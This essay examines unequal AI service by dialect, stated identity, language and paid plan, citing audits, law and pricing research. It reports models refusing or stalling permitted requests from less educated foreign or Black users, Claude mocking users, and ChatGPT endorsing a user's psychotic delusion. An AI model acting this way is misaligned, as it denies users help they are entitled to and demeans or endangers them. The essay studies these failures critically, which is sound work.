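African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) put the number of speakers at around 33 million, including about 80% of African Americans. They built a test named ReDial by hiring 13 speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning in the dialect. Other speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that no number or condition was missing.

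Average accuracy across the late-2024 models fell from 59.7% in Standard English to 52.9% in African American English. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, but about four-fifths of that loss came from the 240 planning problems, where its score dropped from 78.3% to 31.2%. Its overall loss therefore reflects one kind of task more than the dialect in general. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut the overall gap to 4.3 points.

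Unfamiliar text doesn't fully explain the gap. When the researchers added typos to the Standard English problems until the text was as hard to predict as the dialect, the larger models still did better on the misspelt version than on the dialect. Some errors came from misread constructions. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general remark rather than an instruction to use that name. Asking the models to rephrase each problem in Standard English first used more tokens, and their dialect scores were still lower than their Standard English scores without rephrasing.

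Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a revised version of ReDial on newer models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are some of the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Reasoning | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | no | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | no | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | yes | 90.1 | 86.7 |
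| Llama 70B | no | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 70B | yes | 73.7 | 69.3 |

Reasoning greatly improves accuracy in both dialects but barely narrows the gap between them. With GPT-5.5, the gap falls from 3.7 percentage points to 3.1, but the relative difference grows. Speakers of African American English get about a tenth more wrong answers than other users without reasoning, and about a third more with it (12.0% against 8.9%).

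Longer token limits would not help much either, since the dialect takes only about 0.07 more tokens per word. Yang also had nine smaller models read the text one character at a time, which removes any disadvantage from how a tokenizer splits dialect words. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. This suggests the gap comes mainly from training, although it doesn't identify which part.

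Some published gaps are much larger. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports drops of 7 to 20 points for Singaporean and African American English on a broad test of knowledge. But those figures cover only questions that a model had already answered correctly in Standard English, so they miss any gains from questions that it gets wrong in Standard English and right in the dialect.

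### A router that never sees race

A router might receive no names, addresses or photographs, only the answering model's internal representation of each request. Yang trained a simple classifier on such representations from nine models, and it identified the dialect of a problem at least 99% of the time. The router therefore has access to the dialect even if its designers never thought about it, though this doesn't show that the router uses it.

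If engineers used dialect as a proxy for race to give Black users less compute, they would still be discriminating directly. A router that learns on its own to give less compute to speakers of African American English, perhaps because they rarely complained in the training data, is harder to classify. It treats people worse because of their dialect, but some Black Americans don't speak African American English and some other people do, so the racial discrimination looks indirect.

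A router might also assign reasoning based on message length or rare words. That rule is neutral, and it may even give speakers of a dialect more reasoning than other users, because the router can wrongly treat dialect as a sign of difficulty.

Suppose the router turns on reasoning for 50% of problems in Standard English but for only 40% of the same problems in African American English. With GPT-5.5's scores, users get correct answers to 77.2% of the problems in Standard English and 71.0% in African American English. If the router used reasoning for 50% of both, the African American English figure would be 73.8%. The router therefore causes 2.8 points of the 6.2-point gap, and the model causes the other 3.4.

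Saving compute is a legitimate aim, but it can't justify the part of the gap that comes from the router. Reasoning adds 28.4 points in African American English and 27.8 in Standard English, so a provider that wanted the most correct answers for its money would have no reason to give less reasoning to requests in African American English. The 3.4 points that come from the model itself are harder to judge. The provider didn't apply a rule to these users that it could simply remove, and whether this part of the gap is discrimination depends on whether the provider could reduce it at a reasonable cost and has chosen not to.

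### Invented biographies

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) is the best-known audit of how models treat different kinds of user. It compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography placed before the question. One biography introduces Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, and another Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and writes halting English. The questions came from SciQ, which contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, all since superseded.

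Claude's results are the most striking. The refusal rates in this table are averages over both question sets and several biographies, while the accuracy figures come from an experiment with American and Iranian users whose biographies differed as little as possible.

| User in the biography | Refusals (%) | Correct on SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 3.32 | 94.1 |
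| American, less educated | 3.01 | 91.7 |
| Foreign (Iranian for SciQ), highly educated | 3.77 | 94.8 |
| Foreign (Iranian for SciQ), less educated | 10.9 | 69.3 |

Little schooling or foreign origin alone did not make Claude refuse much more often, but the two together tripled the refusal rate. Claude's accuracy for the less educated Iranian user was also lower than the roughly 92% expected if the separate effects of education and origin simply added up. An audit that compared all foreigners with all Americans would have understated the problem, because it would have averaged in the good service that foreign PhDs received.

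The other models behaved differently. GPT-4 answered 95.4% of the science questions correctly for the less educated Iranian and 96.2% without a biography, and it almost never refused anyone. Llama 3 did worse on science with all four of these biographies, including the educated American's, but slightly better on TruthfulQA. MIT News' *Study*, the university's account of the research, describes higher refusal rates for the models generally, but the paper's figures show an increase only for Claude.

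The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It also refused to tell a less educated Russian what type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, but when given no biography it answered "nuclear" and explained why. Such insults were less common as a share of all questions. If the 43.7% rate also held for less educated foreigners, about one in twenty of their questions got such a reply.

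Some of this may have been role-play. A few replies open with stage directions such as "speaks in simple, broken English", as if Claude had treated the biography as a part to play. Such a reply is no better for the user who receives it, but a model may be more likely to role-play when it sees a theatrical biography before an exam question than when it sees an ordinary message from a person with little schooling.

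It is unclear whether current commercial models would do the same. Later studies repeat only parts of the design, on models that anyone can download. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that a stated identity still changed Llama 3.3's accuracy on TruthfulQA, while the facts recoverable from its internal states stayed nearly the same, so the model seems to have encoded the correct answer but given a different one. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models and found that stated identity changed the length of answers and the choice of pronouns but did not weaken safety warnings.

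### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

People seldom state their race before asking a question, but their dialect may suggest it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested stated identity and dialect separately. They asked two open models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In half the conditions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In the other half, the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in Standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

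Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, never refused. Gemma 3, with 12 billion, failed to complete 1,743 sentences, but only 38 of those were outright refusals. In the rest it evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. This is how often it did so:

| What the model saw | Evasions |
|---|---|
| Stated identity: Black | 630 |
| Stated identity: White or Singaporean | 424 each, on average |
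| No stated identity, African American English | 116 |
| No stated identity, Standard English | 95 |
| No stated identity, Singlish | 16 |

In the table, Standard English with no introduction produced slightly fewer evasions than African American English, and only Singlish produced fewer. Most of the drop in evasions therefore comes from leaving out the introduction, which weakens Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets users past the model's defences.

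Changing the user's stated identity from "White" to "Black" in an otherwise identical introduction raised the probability of a refusal or evasion by 7.5 percentage points. This fits the definition of direct discrimination, although the harm was usually no worse than having to resend the request. MIT News and Haq and Saldías both note that chatbots with memory may store such facts about a user. A single remark could then affect every later conversation.

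Answers were also slightly less cautious when users wrote in a dialect. Haq and Saldías scored how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with Standard English without an introduction, the score rose by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish. In one example, users who stated an identity read about a politician's "legal trouble", while dialect users read about a conviction for corruption. Many people would prefer the second answer. None of the requests was dangerous, so the results don't show that dialect weakens safeguards against serious harm.

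Models also judge the writer. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave three models 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a Standard English version. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers measured the gap with

d = (average difference in rating) ÷ (standard deviation of the differences),

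where 0.5 counts as a medium effect. When a model saw one tweet at a time, d for how articulate the tweet was lay between 0.59 and 0.69, in favour of Standard English. When it saw both versions together, most gaps grew, for DeepSeek-V3 by 52% on average. Telling the models which dialect they were reading made the side-by-side gaps larger still for two of the three.

Part of the gap may reflect tidier spelling in the rewritten tweets, but other work has found a gap in the same direction. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated text in African American English as less professional and its writers as less educated.

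These results come from rating tweets rather than answering questions, so they don't directly measure the quality of service. They matter if a provider uses a model to rank users' messages against one another, for example to decide which reports of danger a human reviewer reads first. Scoring each message separately would then be the safer design. Retraining is less dependable. When Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, the gaps shrank for some traits and grew for others.

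### From invented users to real ones

Testing a model with invented user biographies can show that its answers depend on who seems to be asking, because nothing else changes, but not how many people the problem affects. Real users reveal who they are in scattered remarks over many conversations, and they can rephrase a question that got a poor answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, most of which a language model wrote, tend towards caricature and may exaggerate the effects. One describes Jimmy from Texas, who drops his g's, hunts, whittles and repairs old cars, and a model could give him a worse answer because of any of these details.

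Rewritten prompts are more realistic, but it matters who rewrites them. ReDial's dialect prompts, written by native speakers, lowered scores more than prompts made by applying grammatical rules to Standard English. Haq and Saldías wrote only one sentence for each dialect, with help from a language model, and left the rest of the request in Standard English. Even ReDial uses exam problems, which people rarely bring to a chatbot in conversational speech.

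Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate Chinese users' real requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then compared the answers of 34 open models. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases in size, making up for one point of fluency would take a model roughly 1.5 to 4.6 times as large, with a proportional increase in compute per token.

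Fluency in this study, though, includes how fully the writer develops an idea, and a vague request gives any assistant less information. Content and spelling mattered more than vocabulary. Among requests matched for meaning, better grammar went with slightly worse answers. One machine generated the requests, and another judged the answers, agreeing only moderately with human readers. The study is good evidence that less fluent writers get worse help, but weaker evidence that models penalise foreign-sounding English itself.

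All these audits also test models on their own, but people use a whole product, with a router, filters and stored memories. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing a whole product. It sent 1,620 prompts to a copy of Amazon's shopping assistant, which expressed more uncertainty when the prompts were in less prestigious dialects. A provider could go further by asking volunteers for real messages, having speakers of the same dialect rewrite them in Standard English, and sending both versions through the live product. It could then record which model answered, how long it reasoned and how good the answer was.

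### Can it be wrong if nobody meant it?

A model that mocks villagers or stalls Black salesmen may be wronging them, not just malfunctioning, even though nobody at Anthropic or Google wanted this, as far as anyone knows. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a reason to think so in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She argues that equality is less about giving people the same amount of some good than about their standing in relations of respect, where nobody has to accept a place as an inferior. She imagines a government that compensates people for bad luck but insults them by enclosing a letter with each cheque, explaining how untalented or unattractive they are.

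On this view, a worse answer matters partly because of what it expresses about the user's standing. Claude's remark about the small village would be demeaning even if the user found the answer elsewhere a minute later, and a larger token allowance wouldn't make up for it. Chatbots have no contempt for anyone, so the relation that counts is between users and the company, which invites everyone to use the same service and decides which faults to repair. If the company knows that its product talks down to people whom teachers and employers already look down on, and doesn't fix it, it treats their dignity as a low priority. It can do this without hostile intent, just as a town can when it never gets round to building a ramp for its library.

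Adapting to the user is a service when it changes how an answer is explained but not whether the answer is correct. People with little schooling may want shorter words, and a good doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a child and to a colleague without changing the diagnosis. In the biography tests, the correct option was the same for everyone, but Claude chose it less often for some users. A provider can have the model settle the content of an answer without looking at the user's identity and then adapt the wording, as *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation* proposes.

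Models also adapt their wording to users inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues found that answers to poorly organised requests were more poorly organised, which is unhelpful to someone who wants help with a formal letter. In contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that models recognise the dialect but overwhelmingly reply in mainstream English. Many of its speakers may prefer that to an imitation, but they can say which they want, and a model that guesses from their grammar makes that choice for them.

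Providers have a good defence against blame if nobody decided on these differences, at least until someone publishes an audit. After that, leaving the differences in place is a decision, even if the provider is only putting other work first. The defence is also weaker for routing than for training, because a provider can change routing quickly. If a provider has looked for gaps, found a three-point gap in mathematics that is hard to close, and is working on it, it is not obviously treating anyone as an inferior. On Anderson's view, the mockery is much more clearly wrong than the three-point gap.

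A group may also lose in one place and gain in another. Gemma gave the fewest evasive answers to Singlish, yet Singaporean English lowered scores on the knowledge test. If the same person gets both, the gains can cancel the losses, and a complaint about the amount of good service no longer holds. Gains that go to other members of the group don't help the person who lost. In both cases a complaint about disrespect still holds, because good treatment at one time doesn't make an insult at another acceptable.

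### What the law covers

American lawyers call indirect discrimination *disparate impact*. Federal statutes recognise it in employment and housing, so it can apply when an employer uses a chatbot to rank applicants. Federal law offers much less protection to users of an ordinary chat service. The civil rights law on public accommodations lists places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. Another statute forbids racial discrimination in contracts but requires proof of intent, so it would not cover accidental bias in a router.

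Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. Neither step repealed a statute, so individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims over jobs and housing. States can go further. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that recognise disparate impact in public accommodations and address automated tools.

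Federal civil rights statutes generally don't list language, though courts and agencies sometimes treat it as part of national origin. Dialect has even less protection. In 1979 a federal judge ordered the school board of Ann Arbor, Michigan, to help teachers take account of Black English, but the order rested on a statute about language barriers in schools. California's main civil rights law for businesses protects "primary language", but usually only against intentional discrimination, and it doesn't require a business to offer its services in other languages.

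European Union law covers consumer services more directly. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in goods and services available to the public. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and the group doesn't have to prove intent. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to a Bulgarian electricity company that, to prevent tampering, had hung its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, though it hung them below two metres elsewhere. The court treated the practice's offensive and stigmatising effect as relevant, which is close to Anderson's concern.

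The directive doesn't list language or dialect either. The court has named language among the features that make up ethnic origin, but it held in 2017 that one feature alone, in that case country of birth, does not establish it. A speaker of a dialect closely tied to an ethnic group would therefore have an arguable case, but a native speaker of the standard language who left school at fourteen would not. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to examine training data for bias, but a general chat service is not high-risk merely because it answers some people worse than others.

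## Ability to pay: free and paid service

Discrimination law doesn't stop a company from giving better service to people who pay more. Airlines sell legroom, parcel firms sell faster delivery, and AI providers sell larger models, longer reasoning and higher limits. But a larger model can also be safer, so a provider that sells quality may also be selling some protection. That is harder to accept, just as most people would object if an airline charged extra for properly maintained brakes.

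### What free and paid users get

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer both free and paid chatbot plans. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* lists monthly US prices of $8 for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro, with different prices for Go in some countries. OpenAI has since added a $100 version of Pro. Free and Go users get the small Luna model, even when they ask for extra reasoning, while the more expensive plans include larger models and more reasoning.

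Free ChatGPT users no longer have a daily cap on text chats, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* mentions separate limits on uploads, images, voice and data analysis. Free users in some countries also see ads.

Plans have also differed in how long a conversation can be. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a chat with the fast model could hold 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. For a language that takes five times as many tokens as English, as Odia does with GPT-5's tokenizer, the free limit holds only as much text as 3,200 tokens of English. OpenAI has since replaced those models, and the limits may have changed. When a chat is full, a free user can sometimes continue in a new one that starts with a summary, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction. This is usually a minor inconvenience, but it could be dangerous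 if the summary omits something like a penicillin allergy.

Subscribers also have limits, and they can't easily check how OpenAI measures their use. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had miscounted GPT-6.2 use against their allowances. Barlow (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster after the correction. In the worst case, an allowance would cover about 71% as much work as before.

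OpenAI's own tests give some idea of how much the models differ in quality. Until August 2026, free users and subscribers had the same default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. The table shows how that model and its two replacements, Luna and Sol, scored on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers about health. The scores are adjusted so that long answers don't earn extra points. The Professional version tests answers for clinicians.

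| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (both, before) | Luna (free and Go) | Sol (Plus and Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Health answers improved for everyone, but a gap opened between free and paid users who had previously shared a default model. The gap is under 2 points on the general test and about 10 on the clinicians' version. Anyone who objects to it has to explain what is wrong with a change that improved free users' answers.

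The gap in factual errors between Luna and Sol was smallest on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where mistakes matter most. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that answers to these questions with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. Luna thus gave about 19% more faulty answers than Sol. On two other sets of questions, error rates fell by roughly 30% with Luna and 60% with Sol, so Luna made about 75% more errors. OpenAI chose questions that its models tend to get wrong, so everyday error rates should be lower. The gap may have grown since, because subscribers now have GPT-6 models.

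OpenAI doesn't advertise stronger safeguards as a benefit of paying. It treated Luna and Sol as equally risky in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Luna scored slightly higher than Sol on self-harm. But OpenAI ran these safety tests without the filters used in ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether the whole product protects free and paid users equally.

### Psychotic messages on free and paid ChatGPT

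Researchers at Columbia University tested the whole product a year earlier and did find a difference. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis (a loss of touch with reality) might send. The messages reflected five kinds of symptom, including hallucinations, paranoia and an exaggerated sense of self-importance. The researchers paired each one with a control message of similar length and structure but without the psychotic content.

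On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers sent all 158 messages once to each of three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for subscribers; GPT-4o, the previous default; and a version they called "Free", which they used without an account. Two clinicians, who didn't know which version had written each answer, rated all 474 answers as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2). According to the study's dataset (2025), the researchers took the midpoint of the two ratings and rounded it down, which favoured ChatGPT because a 0 and a 1 counted as 0.

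Some answers were very bad. In one example from Columbia Magazine, someone claimed that a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity into a new era. ChatGPT called this "a noble and weighty calling" and wrote a to-do list that began with setting up a council of Earth ambassadors.

The results, which JAMA Psychiatry published in March 2026, take the form of odds ratios. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio compares the odds in two conditions. On the free version, psychotic messages had 25.84 times the odds of a less appropriate rating that control messages had (95% confidence interval 12.45 to 53.66). The statistical model also estimated an *interaction* of 0.33, the factor by which this ratio was smaller on GPT-5 Auto. The implied odds ratio for GPT-5 Auto is therefore

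25.84 × 0.33 ≈ 8.53.

No version reliably gave appropriate answers to psychotic messages. These messages raised the odds of an inappropriate answer about three times as much on the free version as on GPT-5 Auto, and the interval for the interaction (0.16 to 0.68) suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, said they found no statistical difference between GPT-5 Auto and the older GPT-4o.

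The 26 compares psychotic messages with ordinary ones on the same free version, but some press coverage presented it as a comparison between free and paid users. The title of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, suggests the same comparison, although the article quotes Jutla giving separate figures for the two versions. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, wrongly stated that the free version was about 26 times as likely as the paid one to answer inappropriately.

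Calling the free version three times worse would also be misleading, because odds are not probabilities. If, hypothetically, 5% of answers to control messages were rated less than fully appropriate on both versions, the odds ratios would imply rates of about 58% for psychotic messages on the free version and 31% on GPT-5 Auto. The free version would then fail a little under twice as often.

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives another figure, a 43-fold increase in the odds. This comes from a secondary analysis of each version separately, which found odds ratios of 43.37 for the free version, 14.15 for GPT-4o and 9.08 for GPT-5 Auto. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the main analysis, which compares the versions directly, is better evidence of a difference between them.

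"Free" in this study meant having no account, so people with free accounts may have had a different experience. The study also used single messages, and Jutla expects long conversations to go worse. ChatGPT's models have changed several times since the study. In OpenAI's own tests, the October 2025 update greatly improved the default model's answers about psychosis.

Later outside tests have compared models rather than plans. 404 Media described a test that continued delusional conversations for 116 turns. In that test, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. The closest later comparison by plan is OpenAI's own test of Luna and Sol.

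### May a provider sell safety?

The first argument for tiers is that subscribers pay for machines that free users also use. Jutla put ChatGPT's users at 900 million and its subscribers at 50 million, so about one user in 18 pays. Without subscribers, the free service would have to shrink or rely much more on ads. Free users are also better off with a weaker chatbot than with none. When OpenAI lifted the limit on free text chats, it argued that "access shapes opportunity", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*.

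This is a good argument for selling speed and most kinds of quality. But a weaker service is better than none only if its answers still help. The person with the cosmic council, for example, would have been better off with no answer than with a to-do list. When a bad answer does harm, being free doesn't excuse it, because the user would have been safer with no answer.

Protecting free users properly may also cost less than the argument assumes. If 50 million subscribers paid an average of $20 a month, they would bring in $1 billion a month. Spending an extra five cents a month on safety compute for each of 850 million free users would cost $42.5 million, or about 4% of that revenue. The real numbers will differ, but a provider that says it can't afford the protection should be able to show what it would cost.

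Critics of tiers point out that the risk falls on people who can't pay. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a summary of the Columbia study, notes that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the economically disadvantaged. Many of them also can't judge the service they get. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* examined medical records and found that chatbot use that made psychosis worse was most common among patients in their first episode. Someone in a first episode may not know that they are ill, and may prefer a chatbot that agrees with their delusion. The usual defence of tiers, that buyers can choose their own level of risk, doesn't work for them. The size of the harm is still uncertain, and the Columbia researchers want larger studies to check whether chatbots contribute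 to psychosis.

Third parties have the strongest complaint, since they neither chose the plan nor saved any money on it. If safeguards stop a share s of dangerous requests, and each request that gets through enables an expected harm h, then the expected harm per request is

(1 − s) × h.

A less capable model has a lower h, so it can have lighter safeguards without exposing the public to more risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that are "adapted to each model's capability profile". If Luna were half as useful to an attacker as Sol, stopping 96% of dangerous requests to Luna would leave the same expected harm per request as stopping 98% of those to Sol. But attackers can open accounts for the free model without paying, so it may receive more dangerous requests. This reasoning also doesn't apply to mental health, because even a quite limited model can encourage a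 delusion.

### Cars, aircraft and slower printers

Carmakers have sold safety features as extras for decades. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, was optional on many American cars until regulators required it on new ones from the 2012 model year. Buyers of expensive cars got it first and helped pay for its development. If regulators had required it from the start, cheap cars would have cost more, and some people would have kept older, more dangerous ones.

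The same argument is much weaker for a new AI safeguard that subscribers get first. Every car needs its own sensors and valves, while a provider that has already trained a safer model or classifier needs only compute to extend it to free users. Any period of paid-only protection should therefore be shorter for software than for cars. Car buyers also choose extras on top of a legal minimum, so even the cheapest new car has working brakes and seat belts.

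Aircraft are a better comparison when the buyer isn't the person at risk. On the 737 MAX, Boeing charged extra for an indicator that shows pilots the angle at which the wing meets the air. A warning that the two angle sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with the optional indicator. Two aircraft without a working warning crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor set off an automatic system that pushed the nose down.

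Charging for safety was only part of the problem. Boeing had meant every buyer to get the warning, and the worse fault was an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. It is uncertain whether the warning would have saved either flight. But the passengers had no say in which options their airline bought, and few could have judged them. Boeing later made the warning standard and stopped charging for the indicator.

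Companies sometimes spend money to make the cheaper version of a product worse. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper version of its laser printer, with added chips that made it wait, so it printed 5 pages a minute instead of 10. The economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee showed in 1996 that such "damaged goods" can leave everyone better off. Businesses still buy the fast printer, and households get one that they couldn't otherwise afford.

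The French engineer Jules Dupuit described a nastier example in 1849. Railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs, although roofs would have cost little, so that passengers who could afford second class wouldn't travel third.

How much a provider saves by giving free users less therefore matters. Using a smaller model saves a great deal of compute, which the provider can use to serve more people. Turning off a safety classifier that uses little compute would save almost nothing, and its main effect would be to worry free users into subscribing.

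A limit that is normally harmless can become dangerous in an emergency. Tesla used to sell some cars with part of the battery blocked by software, and owners could pay to unlock it. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017, the company temporarily unlocked the full battery so that people could drive further from the storm. Few people would have argued that those drivers should keep the limit because they had paid less. An AI provider can likewise lift a limit on how much its model reasons when a user is in danger, whatever plan they are on, and restore it afterwards.

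### Selling compute that adds little

Paying more doesn't always buy a better answer. Developers usually pay providers by the token, including for reasoning they never see. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pricing gives providers a reason to use more compute than the result is worth.

In their example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and a provider adds 25% to its costs. The provider can answer with little reasoning or a lot. These are the resulting amounts in dollars, rounded to the nearest cent:

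| Reasoning | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain after paying | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 70% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| A lot | 90% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The only competitor can offer this user a gain of at most 38 cents, so the user stays with the first provider either way. The provider chooses a lot of reasoning, which earns it another 19 cents and costs the user 54 cents. More competition would limit this problem, but Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that it doesn't generally remove it. In experiments with open models, the combined benefit to users and providers was up to 19% below the best possible on their measure.

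They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. The provider that offers the most value wins, and the user gets at least as much value as the runner-up could have offered. This removes the waste, but the user may not get much of the benefit. If both providers in the example bid at cost, the runner-up could offer a gain of 50 cents. The winner would use little reasoning and could keep everything above that, leaving the user with 50 cents, slightly less than the 55 cents they get now.

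Flat subscriptions create the opposite incentive, because once someone has paid for the month, every further token costs the provider money and brings in none. A free user brings in at most some advertising revenue. Artola Velasco and colleagues also cite research on providers that save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. A developer may therefore pay for reasoning that adds little, while a free user goes without reasoning that would have helped a lot. Neither way of charging gives a provider much reason to spend compute on safety checks, because customers rarely notice them unless they go wrong.

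### The moment a request arrives

Two people on the same plan can also get different amounts of compute because one writes at a busy time. Sometimes the amount depends on both load and price. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go*, for example, warns of "temporary restrictions during high demand".

In a study from November 2026, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a method for making such adjustments request by request. The system writes a first batch of answers, scores them, and then decides whether to write a second batch before returning the best answer. It expresses the best score so far as u, the share of the model's possible answers to that request that would score lower. With N more answers, the expected improvement is

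(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1)) / (N + 1).

The system writes the second batch only if this exceeds the expected cost, which includes a charge for each answer and each second of waiting. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took.

Suppose u is 0.8 and a second batch would contain four answers, so the expected improvement is about 0.066. Let the penalty be 0.001 per answer and 0.01 per second. If the second batch would take 2 seconds, the total penalty is 0.024, which is less than the expected improvement, so the system generates the batch. If the server is busy and the batch would take 8 seconds, the penalty is 0.084 and the user gets the best answer from the first batch. The same question with the same first answers therefore gets twice as much compute when the server is not busy.

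In simulations, the method matched the quality of always writing a fixed number of answers, with a lower combined total of compute and waiting time. The reduction relative to methods that ignore waiting time was larger when waiting times varied a lot. Jacobson and colleagues know of only one other method that responds to current load, LASER, which lets a model stop reasoning sooner when a server has more active requests.

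The first batch can be slow for reasons other than load, such as long answers. In a language that takes five times as many tokens as English, a batch that would have taken 2 seconds might take about 10. At the prices above, a second batch would then cost 0.104, so the system would treat speakers of that language as if the server were busy, even when it was idle. Jacobson and colleagues didn't test this. A provider could avoid it by comparing the waiting time with the normal time for an answer of that length.

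Because people have routines, the losses from busy periods can fall repeatedly on the same users instead of evening out. A nurse who can write only after an evening shift may arrive at the peak every day, and users in one time zone may regularly share the machines with office workers in another. Providers should cut safety checks last, since a user can wait a few more seconds, but a skipped check may allow harm that can't be undone.

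Engineers have also built schedulers, the programs that decide which request a machine works on next, for fairness between clients. They are meant to stop one client with thousands of requests from crowding out the rest. An influential design from 2024, the Virtual Token Counter by Ying Sheng and colleagues, works as follows:

1. It counts the tokens it has processed for each client, usually giving more weight to tokens the model writes than to tokens it reads.
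2. When a machine has room, it takes the next request from the waiting client with the lowest count.
3. When a client returns after a quiet period, it raises that client's count to at least the lowest count among the active clients, so nobody can save up unused turns.

This scheduler limits the difference in service between any two clients who always have requests waiting to a fixed amount. A provider can also use it to implement paid tiers by giving paying clients a larger share. But the scheduler measures service in tokens, so clients who write in a language that needs more tokens for the same text use up their share on less text.

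Other work on scheduling considers fairness between requests, regardless of who sent them. In *FairBatching*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025) seek a fair balance between new requests and answers already under way. They found that a common scheduler kept the answers under way at least 1,000 tokens ahead of the required pace in total, while new requests waited too long for their first token. Their scheduler gives each token a deadline and can pause answers that are ahead of schedule. This shortened the longest waits for a first token by a factor of up to 2.29 and increased the capacity of a single machine by 20% on average. Such a change can benefit everyone, because the old scheduler used compute on speed that users would hardly notice.

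### Extra review for prominent people

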